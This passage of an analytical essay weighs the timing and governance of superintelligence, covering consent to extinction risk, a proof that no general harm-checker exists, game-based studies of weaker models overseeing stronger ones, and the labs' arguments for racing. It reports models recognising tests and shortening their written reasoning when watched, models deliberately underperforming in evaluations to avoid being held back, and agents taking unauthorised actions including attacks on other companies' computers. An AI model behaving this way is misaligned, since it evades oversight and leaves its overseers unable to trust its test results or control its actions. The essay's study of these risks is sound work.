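Yudkowsky and Soares deny that delaying superintelligence would lead to more deaths, because they think launching it early would kill the sick along with everyone else. They would like humanity to build it eventually, and they reject the choice between now and never. In the meantime they would fund gene therapy, cancer vaccines and narrow AI for medicine, and preserve the brains of people who die in the hope that later medicine can revive them.

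Much of this dispute is about how likely the disaster is. With a risk of 99 per cent, Bostrom's model would give a wait of about 16 years if the risk fell by a tenth each year, and would rule out a launch if it never fell. Anyone who shares Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty about extinction therefore cannot use his numbers to justify hurrying. The choice is harder at a risk of, say, 30 per cent, because a launch would probably save billions of people but might kill them all.

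Bostrom accepts that better medicine would reduce the harm of waiting. He calculates that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90 per cent within five years, they would lose less from a 50-year delay than they would now from a ten-year delay. He doubts that AI short of superintelligence will cut death rates quickly, because new treatments have to go through long trials and then reach people around the world. AlphaFold is evidence for his view, because its predictions did not remove the need for trials or distribution.

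Brain preservation is much more speculative, because nobody has ever revived a preserved brain. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom thinks there is a reasonable chance that existing methods already preserve enough of the brain for later revival, but notes that hardly anyone signs up. If the methods do work, they weaken his case for speed, because a death during the delay might not be final. For example, if half the people who died were preserved and doctors could later revive half of those, waiting would lead to a quarter fewer permanent deaths.

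### Consent to the risk

A heart patient who agrees to surgery risks only their own life, while a company that launches a superintelligence risks everyone's. Yudkowsky and Soares complain that nobody has asked the sick whether they want to endanger their families for a possible cure, and nobody has asked the families either. The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, makes the same complaint about Bostrom's paper. He grants that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

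A risk of extinction differs from the everyday risks people impose on one another without asking, such as the danger drivers pose to pedestrians. A pedestrian's risk is tiny, the law makes careless drivers pay compensation, and the pedestrian benefits from roads too. A risk of extinction could be thousands of times larger, nobody could opt out, and nobody would be left to compensate.

Someone dying of cancer could answer that they never consented to the delay. Whether this complaint is equally strong depends on whether killing people is worse than letting them die of a disease. Someone who judges actions only by their results sees no difference. Under most legal systems and most people's moral beliefs, killing is worse, so a developer needs permission to endanger people, but a government doesn't need permission to leave a dangerous cure undeveloped. A majority vote might not be enough, since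 most people think a majority has no right to gamble with the lives of a minority that refuses.

In a footnote, Bostrom allows the risk in his simple model to stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. A commenter on the paper pointed out that the model therefore makes no distinction between a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies and a plan that certainly kills 97 per cent of people so that the other 3 per cent can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would call the plan mass murder. Bostrom replied that his simplest model shows only when average life expectancy rises, and that such a rise does not make the risk acceptable. He added that there may be reasons to treat killing people by lottery differently from allowing technology to progress. His reply is fair, but it means the model cannot settle whether a launch would be right, because it leaves out the reasons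 that matter most.

An average also doesn't show who gets the cure. Another commenter worried that life extension would go only to the very rich. If one person in ten received it, average life expectancy after a success would be 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40, or 176 years. The model would still favour a launch at any risk of death up to 77 per cent, even though nine people in ten would gain nothing from taking that risk.

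### People who may never exist

Bostrom's two papers reach different conclusions mainly because only the earlier one counts people who may never exist. A serious argument for leaving them out is that nobody is worse off for never having been born, because there is nobody to be worse off. Bostrom explained in 2003 that any large decision changes who meets whom and when they conceive children. Two policies would therefore lead to different sets of future people, and hardly any of those people could say that the other policy would have been better for them.

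Calculations that count possible future people can also make their interests outweigh any harm to real people. Haggstrom recalls Bostrom's 2013 claim that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives. Haggstrom wrote in 2016 that he felt extremely uneasy about politicians taking such reasoning literally. A leader who did could excuse almost any atrocity by claiming that it made extinction very slightly less likely.

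Leaving possible people out has strange results too. One critic of the 2026 paper objects that any earlier generation could have used the paper's reasoning to stake everything on a slim chance of immortality, and that in that case humanity would probably have died out long ago. Under a purely person-affecting view, there is also little wrong with a world in which everyone becomes infertile but lives happily to the end. The critic expects almost any politician to call that a catastrophe. Another commenter doubts that ordinary people feel so strongly, and cites a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people asked directly did not rate extinction as uniquely bad.

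In the same discussion, Bostrom describes the person-affecting view as one possible voice in a "moral parliament", in which several ethical theories each get some weight, and he does not hold it outright. Giving even a little weight to future generations makes the best wait much longer. A reader rebuilt the model for a risk that starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. Someone who cares only about their own lifespan would launch after eight months and could expect to live another 1,120 years. Someone willing to give up a tenth of those years for the sake of later generations would wait 11 years, by which time the risk would have fallen to about 6 per cent, and could still expect to live for about 1,000 years. This is a strong argument for patience wherever safety research is making steady progress.

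### A duty to create superintelligence for its own sake

The possible people might include the superintelligence itself. Torres (2014), in *When Mass Suicide Might be Morally Right*, starts from the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument that the death of all humanity would be far worse than the death of 99 per cent, because it would also prevent every future life. Torres then supposes that a superintelligence could be much happier than any human, just as a human can enjoy things that a guinea pig cannot. If preventing future human lives is a great loss, so is failing to create the superintelligence, and people might have a duty to build it.

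Torres also follows the argument to an ugly conclusion. If the right action is whatever produces the most happiness, people should let a superintelligence kill them if it enjoyed doing so and could feel more happiness than all human beings put together. Many readers will take this as a reason to reject one of the premises.

On a person-affecting view, there is no duty to build superintelligence, because a superintelligence that nobody builds has no interests and so cannot be wronged. A total utilitarian cannot give this answer, but can use Bostrom's argument from 2003. A happy superintelligence would be as valuable in a hundred years as it would be now, so any duty to build one gives a strong reason to get it right but no reason to rush. For a total utilitarian, the best outcome would also have room for happy people.

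Nobody knows whether a superintelligence would feel anything. A system can be extremely capable without being conscious, and one that is conscious might be miserable. Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, warns that developers could create AI in a continuous state of mental suffering. Many people think the duty not to create a miserable being is much stronger than any duty to create a happy one. If they are right, uncertainty about what a superintelligence would feel is a reason for restraint.

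### What a duty to manage requires

Whether or not there is a duty to build superintelligence, anyone who builds it takes on a duty to manage it. The builders would have to look for dangers before they appear, test for them, and decide in advance which results would stop the work. They would also need to keep the ability to correct the system or shut it down. Even if the system worked as intended, someone would have to deal with its effects. Edge's *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?* describes a scenario in which a perfectly obedient machine does everyone's work, and its few owners become enormously wealthy while other people could starve.

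The same essay argues that those closest to the work have the greatest responsibility to anticipate its dangers. Developers know the most about their systems, create the risk and expect to profit from it. These are good reasons to give them the duty to test and to stop, but poor reasons to let them choose how much risk everyone else should bear. According to the essay, it is nearly self-evident that no single company should decide the fate of humanity. Binder's model adds a reason for caution, because it implies that people who care mainly about their own survival, such as an ageing executive who hopes to live for centuries, should rationally accept bigger gambles than would be good for humanity.

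States are better placed to set the acceptable level of risk because they can compel companies to comply and can negotiate with one another. But they can also do this badly, and Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. It might come too early and discredit later ones, move the work to secret or military projects, or harden into an unintended permanent ban. Better chips and methods might also accumulate during the pause, so that AI advanced dangerously fast once it ended. These risks are reasons for governments to design a pause carefully, but governments still have a duty to control a danger that private companies cannot control together.

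Individually, ordinary people have very little influence, so their share of the duty is smaller. They can vote, protest, refuse to work on dangerous projects and demand to know what companies are doing. If developers need the public's consent, developers and governments also owe the public enough information to decide.

### If nobody can manage it

Philosophers often say that "ought implies can", a principle usually credited to Kant. It means that nobody can have a duty to do what is impossible for them. If people cannot control a superintelligence, it seems that nobody has a duty to control it, and a developer might claim to be excused from responsibility.

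The duty to manage a superintelligence begins before launch, not after it. A developer should build one only if they can manage it, and they can always meet this condition by not building one. Similarly, a driver who is about to fall asleep cannot drive safely, but that does not excuse the crash, because the driver could have stayed at home. If managing a superintelligence is impossible and leaving it unbuilt is possible, developers have a duty not to build it.

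This argument applies most clearly to a single developer, who can stop. Humanity can refrain only if enough governments and companies cooperate. Each government can work toward this by restraining its own companies and seeking agreements with others. A developer who expects rivals to go ahead anyway may argue that it is better for someone careful to get there first. This reasoning holds only if the careful developer has a better chance of managing the system, which is not the case if nobody can manage it.

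Someone who looks only at results could defend building a superintelligence beyond human control by arguing that it might treat people well anyway. Bostrom's model allows for this, because it depends on how likely the launch is to kill people, not on whether anyone is in charge afterwards. But consent is most needed when a developer relies on this defence.

People will have to act before they know whether anyone can control a superintelligence. Proof that control is impossible would support a permanent ban. If control is merely beyond present methods, the duty is to wait until someone can show that it works, and to continue the research that might show it. Developers should have to supply that evidence because they propose to put other people at risk, and critics should not have to prove that disaster is certain before development stops.

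## Supervising a more capable system: a proof, an experiment and the models of 2026

A developer who wants to show that people can control a superintelligence needs evidence of how well weaker overseers can supervise stronger systems. No superintelligence exists to test, but computer scientists have proved that no program can reliably tell, for every other program, whether it is harmful. Researchers at MIT have measured how often weaker language models win games against stronger ones that are trying to evade them. Developers and outside testers have also reported how well they can monitor the most capable models of 2026.

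### What computability theory proves

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. One way to prove this is to assume that someone has written a program, Halt, that always gives the right answer. A programmer could then use Halt to write another program, Contrary, which reads the text of a program and uses Halt to check whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. If Halt's result is yes, Contrary runs for ever, and if the result is no, Contrary stops. When Contrary is given its own text, it therefore runs for ever if Halt predicts that it will stop, and stops if Halt predicts that it will run for ever. Halt is wrong either way, so no program can always give the right answer.

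*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) applies this result to AI. It treats a superintelligent machine as a program R that takes in the state of the world D and acts on it. To contain the machine, people would need a checker, Harm(R, D), that decides whether running R on D would harm anyone. A controller would run the program if the answer was no and block it otherwise.

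The proof shows that anyone who had such a checker could solve the halting problem:

1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I in isolation, where it cannot affect anyone. If T ever stops, HaltHarm carries out an instruction that harms people.
3. HaltHarm therefore harms people if T stops, and harms nobody if T runs for ever.
4. Ask Harm whether HaltHarm is harmful. The answer also reveals whether T stops.

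This would work for every T and I, so Harm would solve a problem that Turing proved has no solution, which means no such checker can exist.

For example, suppose T goes through the even numbers above 2, one at a time, and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two prime numbers. Mathematicians have suspected since the eighteenth century that no such number exists, but nobody has proved it. To say whether the combined program is harmful, the checker would have to settle whether there is one.

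To apply the theorem to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine could run any program a computer can run, and that it could take at least one action that would harm people. Both assumptions are reasonable, and ordinary programming languages already satisfy the first. Alfonseca and colleagues add that an older result, Rice's theorem, rules out a general test for any behaviour that some programs show and others do not, so there can be no general test for whether a program is superintelligent.

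### What the proof leaves open

The theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but people can still check particular programs. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with "busy beavers", small programs that write as many symbols as possible before they stop. Among programs with five internal states, the longest-running one known to stop took 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 others seemed to run for ever, though nobody had proved it. No general method can settle such questions for programs of every size, but in 2024 an online collaboration settled the five-state case by working through the remaining programs type by type, and a computer checked the proof.

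Engineers can also design programs to be easy to check. For example, a program with a fixed maximum number of steps always stops. In formal verification, engineers prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, and they have used this for safety-critical work such as scheduling trains.

People can also let a checker answer "I don't know". The paper's definition of containment requires the controller to block every harmful program and allow every harmless one. If people drop the second requirement, they can choose to run only programs that come with a valid proof of safety. Because of the theorem, they would lose the use of many harmless programs, but they would never run a harmful one, provided the proofs covered every relevant kind of harm.

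Alfonseca and colleagues reply that this would lose too much. A machine that helped with epidemics, poverty or climate change would need a general programming language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input, and formal verification works only for much more restricted programs. They may be right, but this is an engineering judgement, which the theorem does not prove. The theorem therefore cannot establish that control is impossible. If it could, that would be a strong moral reason never to build a superintelligence.

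The proof also has very little to do with intelligence. The paper acknowledges that the same reasoning applies to the software in a phone. People run billions of programs without formal guarantees and are confident that none of them will start a nuclear war. The important question is whether anyone could be as confident about a superintelligence, and the paper also acknowledges that computability theory cannot answer it.

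Real computers have limited memory, so in principle a checker could run any isolated program until it either stopped or returned to an earlier state, which would show that it would loop forever. This is impractical because even 300 bits of memory have more possible states than the observable universe has atoms.

For current AI, the halting problem is probably a smaller obstacle than deciding exactly what the checker should prove. A language model does a limited amount of arithmetic to produce each word, so that calculation always finishes, although the programs an agent writes and runs might not. But nobody knows how to define "harms people" as a mathematical property of billions of numbers, especially when the harm depends on who reads the output and what they do next. Proofs are more realistic for simple properties, such as reliable shutdown, which Aguirre hopes engineers can prove.

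### Measuring oversight with games

Without a guarantee, people have to ask how likely oversight is to succeed. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) studies this question for a strategy that several AI companies have considered, in which trusted, weaker AI systems supervise stronger, untrusted ones.

They used Elo ratings, which chess players use to turn results into a measure of skill. If an overseer has a rating of E_G and the system it supervises has a rating of E_H, the overseer's chance of winning is

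p = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

Players with equal ratings each win half the time. A player rated 200 points lower wins about 24 per cent of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins about 9 per cent.

Each model had a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. A gap of 400 points in general rating means people prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven. The researchers had the models play four games against each other and used the results to give every model two more ratings for each game, one as the overseer and one as the system trying to evade it.

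In Mafia, five villagers try to work out which other player is secretly eliminating them. In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question and a third judges which is right. In Backdoor Code, one model adds a hidden flaw to a program and another inspects the program. In Wargames, a model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, another plays the company's monitor, and a third narrates events and decides who won.

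The researchers expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model was capable enough to play, then rise with general ability, and level off when there was nothing left to learn. They tested this with a simple counting game, in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a total and the player who reaches 21 wins. A player who reaches 1, 6, 11 and 16 cannot lose. The results roughly followed the expected pattern, and models that found the best strategy stopped improving. This is encouraging for oversight, because a superintelligence would have no advantage over a much weaker player that already plays perfectly, but few of the tasks people want AI to do are this simple.

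In three of the four oversight games, general ability helped the overseers more than the systems they supervised. In Debate and Wargames it hardly helped the supervised systems, while in Mafia it helped both sides. In the fourth game, Backdoor Code, it helped the models hiding flaws more than the models looking for them. This is worrying, since checking code is one of the main jobs that companies now give to AI. Even so, the best models hid flaws successfully only about half the time against the weakest inspectors.

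### Chains of overseers

An overseer can check a slightly stronger model, which then checks a stronger one, and so on up to a system much stronger than the overseer. Engels and colleagues calculated how many steps would work best, assuming that every check has to succeed.

Suppose a task favours the overseer so much that it beats an equally capable system ten times out of eleven, and that each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill at the task for both sides. If the overseer supervises a system 400 points above it, its advantage disappears and it wins only half the time. If another model is placed halfway between them, the overseer has a 76 per cent chance of successfully checking the middle model, which has the same chance of successfully checking the strongest one. Both checks succeed 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a single check. With two models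 in between, each check succeeds 82 per cent of the time, but all three must succeed, so the overall chance falls to 56 per cent. If the task instead favours the system under supervision, adding models in between lowers the chance of success.

The researchers then used the results of the four games to estimate how often oversight would succeed across a general gap of 400 points if each game used its best number of steps.

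| Game | Estimated success of oversight | Side that gained more from general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% | Overseer |
| Mafia | 13.5% | Overseer |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | System under supervision |
| Wargames | 9.4% | Overseer |

Debate looks much better than the others, but a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time. Success rates fall further as the capability gap grows, and Debate's levels off at about 50 per cent. For comparison, American safety rules require aircraft to have fewer than one fatal failure in 100,000 hours of flight.

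A small risk can also build up if developers take it repeatedly. Engels and colleagues calculate a "half-life" for control, the time it takes for the chance that people are still in control to fall to one half. If a new generation of AI arrives every year and each has a 10 per cent chance of permanently escaping control, the half-life is about 6.6 years. If a generation arrives every four months, it is 2.2 years. If generations arrive yearly but the risk from each is 1 per cent, it is 69 years. Slowing development can therefore keep people in control for longer even if it does not make any single system safer.

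These figures are not forecasts. The researchers told the models to deceive, and a model that had learned to deceive during training might be much better at it. They also measured only single steps and assumed that the chances for each step were independent, although models from the same company may share blind spots. An AI that describes an escape in a game may be unable to carry one out, and real overseers can restrict a system's access, keep records and repeat their tests, which most of the games did not allow. Chatbot Arena ratings also partly reflect which answers people like.

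The study implies that effective supervision depends on the choice of task as well as the gap in ability. Developers can look for forms of supervision in which the overseer starts with a large advantage and gains more from each improvement in AI. For example, a company might require a model to submit work in small, easily checked pieces. But this limits what the model can do, and rivals may not accept the same limits.

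### Monitoring the models of 2026

Supervisors of today's models mostly test how a model behaves and read its "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes down before it answers or acts. Monitorability is how well these methods reveal what the model is doing. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI scientist warns AI could outpace human control calls for slowdowns*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks monitoring matters more as models take on longer and more complex tasks. Nobody can read every step when hundreds of agents work on a project for a week.

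In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* acknowledged that models had become harder to monitor as they became more capable, but it gave no figures for this. OpenAI sells these models, so it has a reason not to exaggerate the problem, although it was also arguing for industry-wide limits on superintelligence. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that Pachocki had called earlier that month for developers to agree on how much monitoring would have to improve before they crossed each capability threshold.

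80,000 Hours (2026), a non-profit that gives career advice, describes safety tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. About half the time, Astra could tell it was being tested. When testers told it someone was reading its chain of thought, it wrote much less. The testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether the model was safe, and the company released it anyway. 80,000 Hours wants AI development to slow down, and its account does not name the testers. OpenAI says it strengthened its safeguards and its monitoring of the model.

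Testers learn less about a model's behaviour when it can recognise their tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 per cent of tasks when it thinks nobody is checking, and it takes 200 tests. If it never recognises a test, it has less than a 2 per cent chance of passing all 200. If it recognises half the tests and behaves perfectly in those, the chance rises to about 13 per cent. If it recognises every test, it will always pass, and testers learn nothing about how it behaves at other times.

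A model that recognises a test may still behave as it would elsewhere, and Astra's shorter reasoning doesn't prove that it was hiding anything. Developers can also read the reasoning without telling the model. But 80,000 Hours reports that researchers have caught other models deliberately doing badly in tests when a good result would have stopped their release. Testers can make tests more realistic and watch models in ordinary use, though a failure there may do real damage.

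According to MyJoyOnline, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that their agents had taken unauthorised actions, including attacks on other companies' computers. Oversight has therefore already failed with systems well short of superintelligence.

### Understanding, correcting and choosing the aim

Controlling a system can mean understanding it well enough to predict what it will do, being able to stop or change it, or deciding what it is for. A taxi passenger chooses the destination and can get out, but may have no idea how the engine works. A geologist may understand a volcano very well and still be unable to stop it erupting.

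A supervisor who can correct a system needs to know when to step in, but does not need to follow all of its reasoning. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) argues that people who decide whether to release an AI system or switch it off must understand its risks and benefits. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues worry that safety documents no longer show that anyone has this understanding. Staff under pressure may not study the documents properly, and an AI system may have written them, so a document can seem convincing even if nobody at the company understands its argument.

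Their remedy is to examine the decision-maker as well as the system. Before a release, the person responsible would have to explain why the system is safe, predict how it would behave in new situations, challenge the argument and revise it when new evidence appears. That person would also list what they do not understand and say whether it matters. The researchers tried the method on an imaginary robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent. They found that looking for gaps in understanding changed the design of the system as well as the documents. They have not yet tested the method on real decision-makers.

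Barrett and colleagues also point out that it would be useful to learn that nobody can understand a very advanced system. A company that found this out before release could decide not to go ahead. If it found out afterwards, it would have to rely on correcting the system. That works only if the harm can be reversed and is slow enough to notice, so an off switch is little use against a mistake that takes effect in seconds.

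Alignment is meant to give a system the right aims, but even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding, as OpenAI accepts. Suppose people ask such a system to reduce disease and it reorganises medicine in ways nobody can follow. If they later decide they care more about privacy or cost, they may not know which parts to change, or what would fail if they changed them. A system without aims of its own, such as Bengio's proposed Scientist AI, would avoid part of this problem, but people would still need to judge its answers before acting on them.

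### Can institutions do the supervising?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people can stay in control of very advanced AI without new technical breakthroughs. They set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades while people and organisations adapted. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent.

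Narayanan and Kapoor replace the word "intelligence" with two others, capability and power (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Capability is what a system can do, and power is its ability to change the world around it. A highly capable program with no money, legal rights or access to other computers has very little power. They also think the fair comparison is between AI and people using AI, because human ability has always depended on tools.

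They therefore look for limits outside the system. A company can give each AI system access only to what it needs for its job, as security engineers already do with ordinary software. Laws can require licences or make companies pay for harm. In their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that an AI system cannot remove limits like these by improving its own design. They also think that people can control AI without aligning it, and that this is not especially hard. They do not want a person to approve every action, because that person would soon approve everything without checking or lose out to a faster, less careful rival. In a World Bank talk, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan predicted that most human work would eventually consist of telling AI what to do and controlling it.

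This view has some support, because institutions routinely govern specialists who know far more than their supervisors. A hospital board can't judge every incision a surgeon makes, but it can compare death rates, ask for a second opinion and dismiss the surgeon. A judge who knows no engineering can decide a dispute about a bridge after hearing experts from both sides. Elected ministers command generals who could easily overpower them.

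But these arrangements depend on conditions that a superintelligence might not meet. A second surgeon can check the first because they have similar skills, while a superintelligence might have no equal except other AI systems, which could share its mistakes. Surgeons also know more than the board about surgery, but probably not about law, money or persuasion. By Bostrom's definition, a superintelligence would be better than its supervisors at nearly all of these. Institutions are therefore much better able to govern a system that is superhuman in one field than one that is superhuman in almost all of them. Institutions sometimes fail to control even people, as when armies have overthrown many of the governments that had legal authority over them.

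The gap between capability and power can also close quickly. A company that wants an agent to run its accounts has to give it access to the money. A very capable system might persuade people to give it more access than it needs. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Much of their argument depends on that prediction, because people operate nearly all of the external limits on AI systems.

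In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens argues that Narayanan and Kapoor are deeply wrong to think people can control AI without technical breakthroughs. She also objects that a technology whose effects arrive gradually need not resemble earlier technologies in other ways. This is a fair point, since slow change gives institutions time to adapt but doesn't ensure that they will succeed. An otherwise sympathetic essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly argues that Narayanan and Kapoor give too little attention to scale. AI can act faster and in greater volume than people can, so a mistake that a supervisor could catch in one decision may already have affected a million decisions.

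Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their view might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. The evidence that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic doesn't show recursive self-improvement, but it makes the possibility harder to dismiss than when they wrote. They still have a strong reply to calls for drastic controls. Narayanan warned in his talk that many defences against superintelligence would concentrate power in a few companies and governments. If AI turned out to be a normal technology, these defences would have created a serious danger needlessly.

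### Losing influence without a rebellion

Institutions could also keep formal authority over AI while the people in them gradually stop exercising it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could lead to an existential catastrophe even if AI improved only step by step and no system turned against its makers. The cause would be the incentives that companies, governments and individuals already face.

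Suppose a company lets an AI system choose its suppliers, and costs fall. Its competitors have to do the same or lose business. Later the system also sets prices and recommends whom to hire, and managers who overrule it usually do worse than those who don't. After some years the managers still sign every decision, but they no longer know enough to make a different one. Nobody forced them to give up control, and each step looked sensible at the time.

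The same thing could happen to governments. States have usually needed their citizens to work, pay taxes and serve as soldiers, which has given rulers a practical reason to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and content. If AI systems did most of the work and governments raised most of their money by taxing the companies that owned those systems, rulers would have much less reason to do so. Citizens could still vote, but a government that ignored them would no longer risk losing the workers it depends on.

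*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sets out one version of this process. As AI becomes more capable, companies use it more widely, it displaces people from paid work, and eventually many cannot afford what they need to survive. Many systems and organisations cause the harm together, and there may be no single event that anyone could have prevented. Each AI system might do exactly what its owner wanted, in which case even a perfect monitor watching every model for signs of rebellion would find nothing wrong.

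This is the hardest case for Narayanan and Kapoor because it assumes, as they do, that change will probably be slow. They see slow change as an opportunity to adapt, but it can also make each loss too small to provoke resistance. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions an interview in which Narayanan seems to describe a future where chief executives leave most of their big decisions to AI. The post questions whether such a technology should be called normal. The executives would still be legally in charge and could correct the system, but in practice they would no longer choose the company's aims.

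*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people steadily lose power. Large numbers of unemployed people would probably protest and vote for parties that promised to restrict AI, and local opposition has already stopped some American data centres. Such resistance is a good reason to doubt that people's loss of power is inevitable. But protest works best while the economy and the government still need the protesters, so people who wait until they lose their jobs might already have lost most of their influence.

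Kulveit and colleagues think humanity can avoid this outcome, though it would take international coordination, extensive regulation and new basic research into how societies work. They want societies to limit the growth of AI's influence and strengthen that of people. Because their argument relies mainly on incentives, and nobody yet has good measurements of how far human influence has declined, they also call for more data. Organisations could collect some of it cheaply. A company or ministry could record how often its staff reject an AI system's advice, and how often the staff turn out to be right. Rejections might become rare only because the advice had improved. To check, the organisation could occasionally give staff advice with a deliberate mistake and see whether anyone noticed.

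## The laboratories' case for building superintelligence themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic warn that people could lose control of superintelligence, but both continue to build more capable models. They argue that somebody else would build superintelligence if they refused, and that the world is safer with careful companies in the lead. OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits as early as 2023, and in 2026 both companies called for such limits and slowed some of their own work.

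### OpenAI's argument in 2023

In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that within ten years AI could conceivably exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They gave two reasons for building it. The first was that they expected it to make the world much better. The second was that they thought trying to stop it would be risky and difficult, because the potential gains are enormous, the cost of building it falls every year and more groups keep joining the work. They wrote that stopping it would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail.

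They proposed that the leading developers either join a single project run by major governments or agree to limit how fast capability grows each year. An international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would audit any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. Smaller projects would need no licence. They admitted that nobody yet knew how to make a superintelligence safe.

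These proposals weaken the point about surveillance. An agency able to find and inspect every large project could also order any of them to stop. OpenAI hoped that tracking computing power and energy use would make the agency workable, and the same tracking would help enforce a ban. A ban would still be somewhat harder to enforce, since a company allowed to continue under inspection has less reason to hide than one facing closure. But inspectors would have to look for secret projects in either case.

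### Would somebody else build it?

This premise is strong for a single company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, OpenAI and Google would carry on, probably with some of its staff.

The premise is much weaker for the companies as a group, because each of them is the "somebody else" in the others' argument. Each could be right that stopping alone would achieve little, even if they could all stop together. Foreign rivals complicate this, but their progress depends partly on the leaders' work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if they could not follow American work.

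The premise also gives no date. Somebody may well build superintelligence eventually, but it matters a great deal whether that happens in two years or in thirty. Amodei himself thinks that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. A company that believes this needs a better reason to build now than that somebody else would do it later.

### Are careful builders better?

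Amodei thinks the risk of people losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He objects to treating the odds as fixed, and he thinks the right choices can make the risks very small.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) gives an example of how this reasoning can justify competing. Suppose a company thinks superintelligence has an 80 per cent chance of going well if the company builds it quickly, but only a 60 per cent chance if a rival does. By the company's own estimates, stopping alone would then make a good outcome less likely.

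This leaves out the company's effect on everyone else. Suppose that, by competing, the company makes the whole field hurry, which cuts the chance of a good outcome to 70 per cent if it finishes first and 50 per cent if a rival does. If the company has one chance in three of finishing first, the overall chance of a good outcome is 1/3 × 70 + 2/3 × 50, or about 57 per cent, compared with 60 per cent if it had stayed out. It would need at least an even chance of finishing first for its participation to do no harm. These numbers are invented, but a company can be more careful than its rivals and still make disaster more likely by competing.

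Amodei partly accepts this. He writes that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence but also accelerates the field, and that the company has surely made mistakes in balancing the two. He also says Anthropic has had incidents similar to OpenAI's worst one, though less severe. "Careful" here therefore means more careful than competitors, which may still be far from safe.

Dario Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects that Amodei does not explain why he thinks Anthropic can build it safely, or why he expects the company to notice if it can't. This is a serious gap, because a promise to stop is worth much more if the company says beforehand what evidence would make it stop.

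### Do leaders shape the rules?

Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top". When people accept a job at Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few candidates have done this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect.

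There is some evidence that this works. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to letting independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI then did the same, and a White House agreement on superintelligence called for similar steps across the industry. But thezvi reports that neither company has given evaluators everything it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

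Rivals can also influence a laboratory's own safety standards. Anthropic had hoped to raise its rivals' standards, but in February 2026 it rewrote its safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Transformer reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The most damaging objection is that this strategy intensifies the race. According to thezvi, Anthropic's pursuit of the lead pushes other companies to compete on capability as well as safety, which is a bad trade if even the best safety practices are inadequate. Amodei says that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in front. If so, Anthropic could give up some of its lead and keep part of its influence. So far, other companies have most visibly followed Anthropic in practices that do little to reduce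 a company's lead, such as admitting evaluators. They have been less willing to follow it in slowing down, which reduces a lead much more. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) points out that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

### From building carefully to building more slowly

The companies had held models back before anyone used the term "pacing". According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei said in October that Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from release from February to June 2026, and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, at what it called a "real competitive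 cost".

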